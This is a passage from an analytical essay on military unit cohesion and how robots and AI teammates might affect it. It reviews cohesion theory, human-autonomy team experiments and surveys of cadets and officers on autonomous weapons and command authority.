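King watched Royal Marines rehearse one of these drills. Before a commander gives orders in the field, soldiers mark out two shallow pits and build models of the ground in them, one of the whole area and one of the objective at about four times the scale. On one exercise, a large stone represented the enemy position, and two sticks behind it represented two dead trees. During the night attack, the trees stood out against the sky, so the young officers on the start line could use them to find their direction. Even special forces soldiers, who read maps well and could each carry one, prefer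 a model. King explains that a model gives everyone the same picture, and everyone knows that the others are using it too.

The names on the model can also link an unfamiliar hill to the unit's history. 42 Commando names its objectives after its commanding officer's daughters, so in the Falklands in 1982 the three summits of Mount Harriet were called Tara, Zoya and Katrina.

King borrows part of the argument from S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that fewer than one in four American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy when they had the chance. King thinks Marshall exaggerated the figure but was right that soldiers on a modern battlefield often feel alone. Marshall's remedy was to teach soldiers to talk to each other in combat, because hearing comrades reminds a soldier that they are still committed.

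Ilmari Käihkö has objected that King focuses too much on small units and too little on armies and states. King (2021), in *Broadening the Perspective on Military Cohesion*, replies that politics was always part of the explanation. Twentieth-century citizen armies often lacked training and appealed to patriotism to compensate, whereas professional soldiers unite mainly around their training and expertise.

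### Whether task or social cohesion drives performance

MacCoun, Kier and Belkin have better statistical evidence than Wong's group in their dispute. Mullen and Copper pooled earlier studies in *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* and found that commitment to the task accounted for the link with performance, while liking among members and pride in the group did not. In the studies that measured cohesion and performance more than once, the more direct effect seemed to run from performance to cohesion, which suggests that cohesion is more a result of success than a cause of it.

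Wong and coauthors replied that separating the two kinds of cohesion was "best left to the antiseptic experiments of academia", as the Palm Center (2006), a research institute that Belkin directed, reported. Their reply does not answer the statistics, but they have a point that cohesion in a laboratory can be very different from a squad's commitment to holding a trench. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2025), a technical report on measuring teams, describes an experiment in which researchers tried to raise task cohesion by offering extra credit, and measured it partly by asking participants whether they would recommend the experiment to a friend.

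In *The Misconceived Construct of Task Cohesion*, Guy Siebold argues for removing task cohesion from the concept of cohesion because it describes how well a group performs, which cohesion should help to explain. King, by contrast, uses "cohesion" to mean combat performance itself. By King's definition, a robot that helps a platoon attack better makes it more cohesive, whatever its soldiers feel about one another. The same platoon could become more effective but less cohesive under Siebold's definition, which is closer to what worries officers.

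### What changes when a machine joins the unit

These theories were about people, so we can only infer how they apply to robots. Robots could increase or reduce the hardship that soldiers share. A squad of nine that keeps two sentries awake through an eight-hour night has sixteen hours of watch to share, or about an hour and three-quarters each. If robots replace two of the soldiers but cannot stand watch, the other seven must each do nearly two hours and twenty minutes. If a robot with a thermal camera takes over one of the two posts, the seven each do little more than an hour. They get more sleep, but each stands watch without another soldier to talk to.

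*Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023), cites research that people in extreme environments tend to exaggerate problems and that the resulting tension can damage a group. A robot that lets soldiers rest may therefore prevent some quarrels, so less hardship does not necessarily mean less cohesion.

Mutual dependence is harder to preserve in teams that include machines. Soldiers who cover one another's advance both give and receive protection. A robot can supply covering fire, perhaps more steadily than a frightened soldier, but the soldiers have no duty to protect it in return. If fear of betraying comrades keeps people fighting, a soldier whose only partner is a machine has one less reason to keep fighting.

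A soldier who operates a robot still depends on comrades, possibly more than before. An operator looking at a screen cannot watch the nearby ground, so somebody else has to, and the others need to know what the robot's camera shows. This mutual dependence could create a strong bond, provided that the rest of the squad thinks the operator is doing a fair share. Someone who sits behind a wall with a controller during every assault may seem to be avoiding the danger. Rotating the job would help, though the squad would then have less practised operators.

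Robots also allow units to spread out, since a few soldiers with sensors can watch ground that once needed many more. In his 1985 book *The Human Element in Combat*, William Darryl Henderson predicted that as weapons developed, cohesion would become more important and also harder to achieve, partly because of dispersion and isolation. Marshall's remedy of talking depends on a working radio when soldiers are far apart. An isolated soldier can't learn from a robot's status message whether the others are still there, so a robot that relayed their voices would be more useful.

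Soldiers' confidence in their leaders depends partly on whether those leaders share the danger. Few soldiers would think less of a lieutenant for sending a robot through a door first, but they might think less of one who directed both the robot and the squad by video from two kilometres away.

King's work on drill suggests a less obvious problem with replacing models made of earth and sticks with headsets that show every soldier the route. The headsets resemble the individual maps that King's soldiers could have used but did not. Even if every headset showed the same picture, no soldier would have watched the others learn it. In *Why They Fight*, an article that shares its title with the Iraq study, Pawinski and Chami (2019) argue that individual motivation produces task cohesion, which produces unit cohesion, and that motivation depends partly on a feeling of autonomy. Soldiers who follow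 a headset all day may feel that they have little autonomy.

King also gives some reason to expect that units could adapt. King credits professionalism with allowing combat units to integrate women, gay soldiers and soldiers who are not white, though not without conflict. That argument concerned people, who can become comrades in ways that a robot cannot. But it implies that shared training can matter more to a unit than familiarity, so soldiers who had trained with a robot might work around it without losing cohesion.

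### How machines could strengthen cohesion

The strongest case for robots is that they could keep people alive. Suppose a platoon of thirty-five loses two soldiers a week and replaces them at once, and everyone faces the same risk. After ten weeks, about nineteen of the original soldiers remain. If robots take over enough of the dangerous work to halve the losses, about twenty-six remain, and the number of pairs who have served together throughout rises from 171 to 325. The divisions Bartov studied kept fighting despite heavy turnover, but a platoon whose members survive has more time to train together.

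Success should also strengthen cohesion, if Mullen and Copper are right that performance affects cohesion more directly than cohesion affects performance. A robot could therefore strengthen cohesion by finding an enemy machine gun before the platoon walks into its fire, or weaken it by breaking down at the start line, which might also lead soldiers to argue over the decision to bring it.

Neubauer and colleagues note that armies want robots as team members partly to reduce the risk to soldiers, but warn that adding robots to human teams may disrupt the teams' homogeneity and so their cohesion and resilience. Measuring how often either happens requires deciding which parts of cohesion a machine can share.

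### Which parts of cohesion might carry over

Lakhmani, Neubauer and colleagues (2022), in *Cohesion in human–autonomy teams*, reviewed research on human teams and considered how an autonomous teammate might change each element of cohesion. They called the subject underexplored and offered expectations for later researchers to test. They expected teams with machines to work differently from all-human teams.

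The Army Research Laboratory report, written by largely the same people, describes task cohesion as the easiest part of cohesion to apply to machines, because people and intelligent agents already need common goals to work together. The researchers expected pride in the group to matter less, especially once autonomous systems are common and no longer a status symbol. They also distinguished liking a group's members from liking the group itself, so a soldier could be glad to belong to a robotics platoon and have no feelings about the robots.

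The report gives more weight than usual to complementarity, the idea that teams hold together when members have different skills and make up for one another's weaknesses. This idea suits machines well because they can add abilities the squad lacks, such as seeing in the dark. A robot that does a rifleman's job slightly worse adds little and needs maintenance.

People who come to see themselves as part of one larger group tend to accept former outsiders, according to research that the report cites. But if the larger group ignores the differences between its subgroups, their members become more defensive. Simply announcing that a robot is part of the team might therefore irritate the infantry or the robot's operators.

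Machines seem to fit the task side of cohesion better than the social side. This should reassure armies if task cohesion matters more to how soldiers perform, as MacCoun and colleagues argue, but worry them if soldiers fight mainly because of their bonds with one another, as Wong and colleagues argue.

### The Army Research Laboratory's cohesion scale

Neubauer and colleagues set out to build a questionnaire for teams of people and machines. They began with 134 statements drawn from existing scales for human teams. Eleven experts each marked every statement as unsuitable, important or extremely important.

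The researchers then used a content validity ratio to decide which statements to keep. The ratio is the number of experts who gave the top mark minus half the panel, divided by half the panel. It runs from −1 if nobody gave the top mark to +1 if everybody did. The cut-off was 0.59, which chance agreement was unlikely to reach. A statement needed nine top marks from the eleven experts, since nine give a ratio of 0.64 and eight give only 0.45. This left 82 statements.

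To try them out, the researchers chose 18 clips from the animated series *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* that showed human–robot teams with high or low levels of particular kinds of cohesion. They used clips because the pandemic prevented work in person and few real human–robot teams existed. At West Point, 294 cadets read short scenarios that asked them to imagine belonging to such a team, watched the clips, and rated the teams on seven-point scales. After every clip they also answered a ten-item cohesion questionnaire, adapted from one for sports teams, as a benchmark.

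In a good set of statements, answers to statements about the same thing had to agree with one another, and ratings had to differ between high- and low-cohesion clips. Cadets also had to understand the statements in the same way in both kinds of clip, a property called invariance. If "respect" suggested friendship to a cadet watching a happy team but obedience to the same cadet watching an unhappy one, the two ratings would measure different things and subtracting one from the other would be pointless.

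Nine statements did well enough for the researchers to recommend them with confidence:

- Four are about complementarity, such as whether members compensate for each other's weaknesses.
- Three are about morale, such as whether the person dislikes how human and autonomous members work together.
- One asks whether leaders understand what the team can do.
- One asks whether the team learns from challenges.

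Cadets rated the high-cohesion clips above the low-cohesion ones by 1.35 standard deviations for complementarity, 1.61 for morale and 2.11 for leadership. The gaps are large, but the researchers had picked the clips to be different. The ratings show that cadets could tell a team that worked well from one that did not. The study did not compare these teams with all-human ones, so it cannot show how a robot affects a team.

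The evidence for the statement about learning from challenges is weaker than for the others. The statement belongs to a group about the team's belief in its own abilities. The report's summary table gives a gap of 1.51 standard deviations for this group, but the text gives that figure for shared language. According to the text, the statement about learning failed the strictest test of invariance. Berg, Neubauer and colleagues still count belief in the team's abilities among the successes, alongside complementarity, in *Psychometric Properties of Team Resilience and Team Complementarity*, a shorter account of the same study.

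The statements about task cohesion, social cohesion, pride and belonging all failed the invariance tests, so the questionnaire could not reliably compare these things between clips. This is unfortunate, since liking and belonging are much of what officers fear losing. The failed tests do not mean that human–robot teams lack these things.

The benchmark is supposed to measure task cohesion, social cohesion and attraction to the group separately, but the cadets' answers did not fit that structure for any of the 18 clips. Neubauer and colleagues describe the correlation between their best statements and the benchmark as strong, but the reported correlations range from 0.22 to 0.49. Boredom may have affected the results. Each cadet had to watch the clips and give 344 ratings within an hour and a half, and nearly a quarter of the cadets rated low-cohesion scenes at least as highly as high-cohesion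 ones.

The scale was still unfinished in April 2023. Its developers had tested it on cadets judging fictional teams, but not in a working unit. For the next round, they wanted a different benchmark and perhaps more than 500 respondents. The nine statements can measure a person's impression of how well a team of people and machines fits together, how it feels to work in it, and whether its leaders understand it.

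*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reports that higher-performing crews of armed robotic vehicles spoke more formally and used more words about perception, such as seeing and hearing. This fits King's emphasis on communication drills, although crews may talk this way because they are already skilled. The technology was also at an early stage and completely new to its users.

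### Experiments with AI and robot teammates

If people feel closer to an AI they regard as a teammate, an army might be able to build cohesion by introducing it as one. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) tested this premise online in *Working With AI*. Of the 484 participants, 217 met the study's criteria, and about 150 of those read a description of a working day with an AI system in recruitment or science. The description presented the AI as a tool to 81 of them and as a teammate to 65.

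Describing the AI as a teammate or as a tool made almost no difference to how participants saw it. On a five-point scale of how much the AI seemed like a teammate, the "teammate" group gave it 2.68 and the "tool" group 2.56, a gap that chance could easily explain (standardised effect 0.09, p = 0.30). On a scale from 1 for a tool to 100 for a teammate, the averages were about 31 and 28, so both groups saw it more as a tool than a teammate.

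Hoffmann and colleagues then ignored the descriptions and analysed how people had rated the AI. Those who saw it as more of a teammate reported much more cohesion with it (standardised effect 0.74), and those who saw it as more of a tool reported slightly less (−0.14). Trust in the AI also correlated with cohesion (0.62). Because the experiment had failed to change people's views of the AI, these results are correlations and do not establish cause.

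Ratings of the AI as a teammate and ratings of cohesion with it may not measure separate things. Their correlation was 0.80, so they shared 64 percent of their variation. One questionnaire asked whether the person and the AI formed a social unit, and the other asked whether they had a good relationship. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. The failed part of the study is more useful to an army, because it suggests that calling a machine a teammate does little by itself.

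In *When robots reshape teams*, Spenceley and Mehta (2026) had 42 mostly young adults, in pairs of strangers, search a virtual building for disaster victims. One member of each pair was the mission commander, and the other was a safety officer who watched for dangerous gas. A third team member, the navigator, gave directions when asked. Each team did five three-minute searches with a researcher posing as a participant in the navigator role, and five with a virtual robot that a researcher controlled from behind a curtain, using recorded phrases. Both navigators gave the same information.

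Commanders trusted the robot less than the human navigator, although it was just as good (effect size *d* = 0.69, a medium to large difference). The safety officers' trust did not change significantly, perhaps because they dealt mainly with the commander. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human and 4.21 with the robot, a difference that could be due to chance (*d* = 0.34, p = 0.18). Trust in the team as a whole also changed little. Commanders rated it 6.15 out of 7 with the human and 5.79 with the robot, and safety officers gave an average of 6 with each.

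A measure that the researchers call stopped communication rose from about one second per trial with the human to about six with the robot. The article describes this in one place as time when the team stopped communicating and in another as time when it stopped moving in order to talk. Silence might mean that the robot had weakened the bond between the two people, whereas a halt to talk might mean that they had turned to each other to decide what to do about the robot. In their discussion, the researchers favour the second reading, suggesting that a distrustful commander stopped to get the team's bearings.

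Spenceley and Mehta also recorded both participants' brain activity. When the navigator was a robot, one signal associated with social thinking was weaker in the commanders (*d* = 0.56), and the two participants' brain activity was slightly more synchronised at several places on the scalp. Some researchers treat such synchrony as a sign of social cohesion, but in this study teams with more of it found fewer victims.

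The synchrony result calls for caution because the differences were tiny (for example, 0.373 against 0.382 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. If they compared all 32 electrodes in each of four frequency bands and overall, they made 160 comparisons, and about eight would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. They report six significant differences, though all are in the same direction.

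*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports a clearer drop in performance. Human teams scored much higher than teams with an AI member, and the type of team accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in scores, going by the published statistics. The difference was not significant on easy tasks. Human teams also gained more from experience, which may matter for soldiers, who train together for months. But a team can score badly because its AI is hard to coordinate with, even if its human members get along well.

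### Cohesion with a machine and cohesion among soldiers

Hoffmann and colleagues asked people how close they felt to an AI. Officers who worry about cohesion want to know how close soldiers will feel to each other, and closeness to a machine and closeness among soldiers could move in opposite directions. Soldiers might grow fond of their squad's robot but talk to one another less because they are all watching its video feed. They might also become closer by complaining about a robot they detest.

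A squad of nine people contains 36 pairs. If robots replace two of the people, 21 pairs consist of two people and 14 consist of a person and a robot. A question about "the team" covers both kinds of pair. One of the morale statements that Neubauer and colleagues recommend concerns a person's feelings towards working with human and autonomous members together. A soldier who is devoted to the people in the squad but cares nothing for the robots has no good way to respond to it.

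*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) describes an experiment closer to the military question. The researchers put 69 people into 20 teams, which solved problems by video call with an AI assistant, and measured social cohesion, language, attention and shared understanding. They randomly varied whether the assistant was helpful and whether it sounded human or robotic. Every team had an assistant, so the experiment can test whether one kind affects a team differently from another, but not whether the people would have been closer without one.

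Testing that would mean following the same soldiers with and without a robot through weeks of training, long enough for them to get cold, tired and annoyed with one another. Drone crews and bomb-disposal teams come closer to those conditions than any laboratory study. Spenceley and Mehta's participants, for example, got to know each other in five to ten minutes of introductions and planning a picnic. The cadets who rated the risk to cohesion in 2019 were making a forecast.

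## What surveys of cadets, officers and soldiers found

In early 2019, researchers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra asked more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen how they felt about fighting alongside robots. The academy educates future officers of the Australian army, navy and air force. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) believed this was the largest survey yet of serving military personnel on autonomous technology. The survey is also one of very few in any country to list weakened command authority and damaged unit cohesion among the risks.

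Of the respondents, 97.6 percent were between 18 and 24, and about 27 percent were women. Army cadets made up 45 percent, air force cadets 33 percent and navy midshipmen 22 percent. They were preparing for a first command, which for an army cadet might be an infantry platoon. The results are the views of one group of future officers, who answered three years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made armed drones familiar.

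Galliott and Wyatt wanted to test a common assumption that military people are more willing than civilians to accept autonomous weapons. They could compare their results with existing polls of civilians. In an Ipsos poll of 1,000 Australians for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on such weapons, 59 percent opposed them, 16 percent supported them and 25 percent were unsure.

### Willingness to deploy with robots

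The researchers asked the cadets how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included "potentially lethal robots". They described four levels of autonomy, which Galliott and Wyatt set out in a note:

1. A human operator controls every function of the robot.
2. A human operator controls the robot, but it can perform some preprogrammed functions by itself.
3. The robot uses preprogrammed decision-making to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight.
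4. The robot imitates human decision-making, creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes.

At the first level, 27 cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling and 24 were unsure, so about 94 percent were willing to some degree. That share was about 87 percent at the second level and 51.7 percent at the third, where 16.6 percent were unsure and the remaining 32 percent or so must have been unwilling.

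At the fourth level, 41.9 percent of navy midshipmen, 48.2 percent of army cadets and 50 percent of air force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with robots. Weighted by group size, that is about 47 percent. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority would be unwilling", but their figures show a majority only if cadets who were unsure are included. They did include unsure cadets in a note on the third level, where they describe 189 of 365 army cadets as having expressed discomfort, although about 60 of the 189 had said only that they were unsure.

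A GovExec news article, *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020), took the claim further by presenting the cadets as "frontline military personnel" who were more apprehensive than their commanders. The cadets were students, and the researchers had not surveyed any commanders.

A robot at the third level, which decides how to use force inside a set area, would already seem to meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and a bare majority of the cadets would have deployed with it. The fourth-level robot, which many of them were reluctant to deploy with, also gives itself tasks. An officer could object to that for the same reason as to a soldier who ignored the platoon's orders and acted on his own, so some of the cadets' reluctance may have come from wanting to protect command rather than from distrusting machines.

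The wording probably affected the answers too. Remote-controlled gun turrets on the Australian army's Bushmaster vehicles fit the first description, yet 27 cadets had reservations about it. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with such a turret. They suspect that cadets react more to the idea of a robot using lethal force than to what the machine does. They cite a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 percent to 27 percent if the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. The Australian cadets were told how independent each robot was but had to guess how well it worked.

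Lieutenants seldom choose what equipment their platoon takes to war, so willingness is an odd thing to measure in an army. Galliott and Wyatt have a more realistic worry. They expect that if a platoon commander distrusts a robot, the soldiers will too, and the platoon will find reasons to leave it behind even if doctrine requires its use. That would be a small failure of command authority, because someone higher up had told the platoon to use it.

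### How the cadets rated authority and cohesion

The researchers then listed 13 possible risks and asked how important each was to the cadets' willingness to deploy with autonomous systems. These are the results for the six that bear most closely on command and combat:

| Risk | Cadets who rated it "important" |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate targeting and identification | over 86% |
| Safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
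| Accountability | 59.4% |
| Weakened command authority | 53.8% |
| Damaged unit cohesion | 45.4% |

Just over 9 percent of the cadets were uncertain how to rate command authority, and about the same share were uncertain about cohesion.

Galliott and Wyatt were concerned by the low rating for cohesion. They concluded that future officers would benefit from more training, simulation and war-gaming to understand how these systems might affect command. Their conclusion assumes that the cadets rated authority and cohesion lower because they did not appreciate the danger.

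More than half the cadets called weakened command authority important, and nearly half said the same of cohesion. These ratings were lower than those for safety and accuracy, but the cadets still took both risks fairly seriously compared with how they rated several of the benefits. Reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians scored between 83 and 89 percent, but several other supposed advantages averaged only about 40 percent, and lower costs scored 26.5 percent.

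The table also leaves out cadets who chose "somewhat important". It shows 75.5 percent for loss of control and 59.4 percent for accountability, but adding the 13 and 29.1 percent, respectively, who rated these risks somewhat important brings both totals to 88.5 percent. The cadets were therefore about equally likely to think each risk worth considering, though more of them felt strongly about loss of control. Most also rated authority and cohesion at least somewhat important, as they did every other risk on the list. Conflict with the values of their service was the risk they most often called unimportant.

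A bigger problem is that the cadets rated how much each risk influenced willingness to deploy, not how likely or how harmful the risk was. A cadet might think there is a 60 percent chance that a robot will make a platoon less close and a 2 percent chance that it will fire on its own side, and be willing to deploy despite the first risk but not the second. That cadet would rate accuracy as more important than cohesion, while expecting damage to cohesion to be thirty times as likely.

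Some cadets may have considered the matter and decided that robots would do little harm to the bonds in a platoon. They could be right, since soldiers have adopted many new machines without damaging their relationships with one another, and some research on cohesion suggests that a robot that helped a unit succeed would bring its members closer. These cadets would have given the same survey answer as those who had never considered the question. Galliott and Wyatt would need separate evidence that the risk is large before calling that answer a gap in understanding, and there was little such evidence in 2019.

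Inexperience is probably part of the explanation. A student who has never given an order that soldiers resented may think authority comes with the rank. This would support Galliott and Wyatt's reading, but it also makes the survey a weaker guide to the risk itself, because inexperienced people could as easily have rated it too high. If many cadets had been unable to judge, one might also expect more of them to say so, but 9 percent were uncertain about authority and cohesion, compared with about 13 percent for psychological harm and for conflict with service values. Some cadets may still have been confident about a risk they knew little about.

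Galliott and Wyatt also recommended more training in response to both high and low levels of concern. They argued that the academy should train cadets to trust the machines, because the cadets worried a great deal about safety and accuracy, and to see the dangers, because they worried less about authority and cohesion. Both kinds of training may be worthwhile, but the ratings provide little support for recommending more training if high and low ratings lead to the same recommendation.

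The categories also overlap. A robot that shot a friendly soldier would damage the platoon commander's standing and the platoon's cohesion, so a cadet who cared about both might reasonably have marked accuracy as the important risk and seen the others as consequences. Loss of human control is close to a question about command, since someone who cannot control a machine has lost authority over it. The 75.5 percent who rated that risk important may have been worried about authority over machines, and the 53.8 percent about authority over people.

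Galliott and Wyatt justified the proposed training partly on the grounds that several armed forces planned to use AI in command and control, but their survey questions concerned robots in combat teams. They left AI in headquarters to later research, and suggested studying whether junior officers' views would change if, for example, a digital assistant sorted intercepted signals for a battalion command post. The 53.8 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about whether commanders will come to defer to software, as some fear. Wyatt has since written about command as a co-author of the chapter by Hepworth and colleagues, but it presents a concept and a fictional story, not a survey.

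The researchers could have cleared up some of this by talking to the cadets. They recommended follow-up interviews or focus groups, and a separate survey of non-commissioned officers and long-serving soldiers. Sergeants would be particularly useful to ask about cohesion because they have seen platoons hold together or fall apart under several lieutenants.

Army cadets were the most likely to call safety and accuracy important, and navy midshipmen were generally more willing to deploy with robots. Galliott and Wyatt argue that service culture cannot fully explain these differences, because the cadets had done most of their training together. The three services may attract different people. Someone who chooses the infantry expects to walk beside the robot, whereas a midshipman expects to be aboard a ship that already carries automatic defences.

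### Later papers on the Australian cadets

Galliott and Wyatt published more from their research on cadets over the next two years. In a paper on design, they concluded that ease of use would be less of a barrier to trusted deployment than making the machine's decisions robust, transparent and reliable, and enabling officers to monitor the systems nominally under their command. The features they asked about included ways to find out who had authorised a robot's actions, what it planned to do next and whether it had understood an order.

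A sergeant would want to know much the same things about a new private. The first of these features also matters when two headquarters can both send instructions to a platoon's robot, a problem the cadets' ratings do not measure. If the lieutenant cannot tell which headquarters has just sent an instruction, the lieutenant's authority over the robot is mostly nominal.

Galliott and Wyatt (2021), in *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, used the same four levels of autonomy to compare future officers' views with the main arguments in the scholarly debate. Finnish researchers who later drew on the paper concluded from it that officers want people to remain involved in decisions, and that they trust a system more as they come to understand how it works.

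In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 book chapter, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka also drew on a survey of the academy's cadets, apparently the same one. They argue that Australian cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". Galliott and Wyatt had emphasized that a significant majority would refuse to deploy with fully autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true, because the cadets accepted some robots and not others, but each gives quite a different impression of the cadets' views when read alone. The chapter also warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of practice in making moral decisions, which resembles the worry that commanders will lose practice in making tactical ones.

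By the end of 2021, Wyatt and Galliott were describing the finding on authority more simply. In *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives* (2021), they wrote that the cadets considered the deterioration of command authority, like procurement costs, significantly less important than safety and harm to civilians. That is true, but it groups a risk that 53.8 percent of cadets rated important with a matter that interested far fewer of them.

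The new survey in that paper covered 48 scholars and policymakers, mostly in the Asia-Pacific region. Wyatt and Galliott asked them who should bear responsibility if an error led an autonomous system to attack a civilian vehicle. About 57 percent ranked the manufacturer among the three most responsible parties, 56 percent the designers, and 47 percent the commander who ordered the system's use. Judging by the percentages, only about 34 people answered, so the gap between manufacturer and commander is about three people. No Australian ranked the commander first, while about two-thirds of the Indonesians and Singaporeans placed the commander in the top three. The survey included only ten Australians, so this is at most a hint that countries might differ over how responsible a commander is for a machine's actions.

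### Ground controllers and crewed aircraft

Most of the Australian cadets had never worked with the robots they were imagining. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned people who depended on such machines in their jobs: American joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help to call in strikes. They described the results in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 and in a longer academic article in 2019.

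Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the controllers' preferences depended on the danger to troops. When ground forces were under fire, the controllers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones, which Macdonald and Schneider called the "warm fuzzy" problem. Others, notably drone operators, disputed the findings.

Those drones had human pilots in ground stations, so the controllers could talk to a person either way, and autonomy cannot explain their preference. Shared danger might explain it, if soldiers under fire feel that a pilot overhead has more at stake than one on another continent. That would fit the older theories of cohesion, and it would suggest that a lieutenant would have trouble leading an assault by video. The controllers may also have had practical reasons. A pilot in a cockpit can look around, while a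 drone crew sees only what the camera shows, and a satellite link adds delay.

A survey of preferences cannot easily separate these explanations, which have different implications. Better cameras and faster links would address the practical objections, but they would not satisfy a soldier who wants the person providing support to be at risk too. The answers also date from the 2010s, when American drones mostly supported counterinsurgency campaigns. Soldiers who have since relied on small drones flown from the next trench by someone in their own battalion may feel differently.

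### American soldiers and cadets

Researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, questioned more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024, some after mock battles and others online. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes four questionnaires. One, on robots in battle, drew 140 responses, and another invited 88 people to write freely about lethal autonomous weapons. The other two, with 22 and 10 respondents, covered how confident an AI should be before a soldier acts on its output.

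The soldiers generally encouraged the development of autonomous weapons and expected them to increase firepower, improve survival and reduce workload. At that time, they did not regard the weapons as possible "battle buddies", teammates or replacements for human fighters. Civilians in Hoffmann and colleagues' online experiment also saw AI as more of a tool. Hepworth and colleagues, by contrast, write that the roles of machines in command and control are shifting "from tools to teammates".

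Soldiers who think of a robot as equipment are unlikely to transfer to it the loyalty they owe the rest of the squad, which should ease one fear about cohesion. But equipment can still affect how people work together. The respondents thought somebody would have to stay close to an AI system and watch it with extra care to make sure it worked properly. In a squad of nine, that would occupy one soldier in nine. Whether the others see this duty as a contribution or as an excuse to avoid other work could affect cohesion more than anyone's feelings about the robot.

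On authority, the soldiers wanted commanders and operators to be able to control a weapon at every stage from finding a target to striking it, with an emergency stop to prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. They also wanted to know how a system had told friend from foe. In written answers, some asked for at least 90 percent accuracy in telling the two apart, and some for no chance of friendly fire. Opinions on lethal use ranged from refusal to full acceptance of the AI's decisions.

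Mezzacappa and colleagues present their findings as preliminary and acknowledge that their questions did not distinguish clearly enough between partly and fully autonomous weapons, and that some were hard to read. They could collect little information about the respondents. They would prefer to ask soldiers about a particular weapon after hands-on use, because answers about weapons in general depend on "abstract theoretical speculations". This criticism applies even more strongly to the Australian cadets' answers, since many of the American soldiers had at least just come from a field exercise.

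In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) questioned the assumption that junior personnel will trust AI more readily than their seniors do. Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute describes randomised survey experiments in late 2023 with nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets did trust AI more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission's success.

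This result differs from that of the Australian survey, in which accuracy topped the list, but the method may account for much of the difference. People who rate concerns one at a time can call all of them important. Lushenko's cadets had to judge whole systems that might be strong in one respect and weak in another, and some evidently accepted less accuracy for a better chance of winning. A similar choice, such as one between a more accurate robot and a more cohesive platoon, would have shown more clearly how much cohesion mattered to the Australians.

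In the War College podcast with colleagues, Lushenko added that senior officers had learned to support capabilities they do not trust, because the military's leadership regards AI as a decisive advantage. This seems more worrying for command authority than open scepticism would be. Captains usually know when their commander doubts a piece of equipment, and if the commander praises it anyway, they may wonder what else he or she is saying only to please superiors. In the same discussion, Sparrow cautioned against deferring to younger officers merely because they have grown up with digital technology, arguing that people may be less critical than they should be of something they are used to.

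The gap between support and trust is also a reason to be careful with every survey in this field. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) argues that leaders create norms that influence whether their subordinates adopt new technology, and that the desire to meet these expectations is probably strong in armed forces. Officers surveyed at a staff college may therefore give the answers they think a modern officer should give.

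Lushenko also defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. That definition makes sense for a weapon, but it has little to do with whether soldiers trust the person who ordered its use. Most research on military opinion has measured trust in the technology. If soldiers relied completely on their targeting software but lost respect for the officer who approves its recommendations, a questionnaire about trust in AI would show high trust and miss the loss of respect.

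### British, Finnish and other officers

Surveys outside the United States and Australia are scarce. Miron and colleagues (2025) studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. Lushenko reports that these officers judged the use of AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions by much the same considerations as American officers, who weighed the system's technical qualities, its expected results and the oversight of its use. He also mentions research on Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI, which he describes as more descriptive than experimental. He cites a 2017 study by the Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen as an example of work claiming that service members defer to machines uncritically, a claim his own results contradict.

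The most direct recent question about authority comes from surveys of officers taking the Finnish general staff course between 2023 and 2025, which Turunen and Keinonen report in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 conference paper. The 134 officers who answered, 69 percent of those invited, came from all branches of the Finnish Defence Forces and the Border Guard. Officers at this level have usually served for ten to fifteen years, so unlike the Australian cadets they had held positions of command.

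Turunen and Keinonen asked the officers whether they agreed that advanced AI could run clearly bounded military operations on its own, "including giving orders to soldiers". They told the officers to assume that the law allowed this and that other NATO members had approved something similar. Many replied that AI should not make decisions for humans, especially about lethal force or other matters that affect human lives, and that a person must remain responsible. Some thought AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. Others observed that when an order is necessary and there is practically no alternative to it, a machine could issue it as well as a person could.

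If only one action is possible, as in that last answer, the commander has no choice to make, and a machine that gives the order doesn't replace anyone's judgement. But someone still has to decide that no alternative exists. In the story of the lieutenant at the river crossing, a program with information only about the hill might have identified occupying it as the only option.

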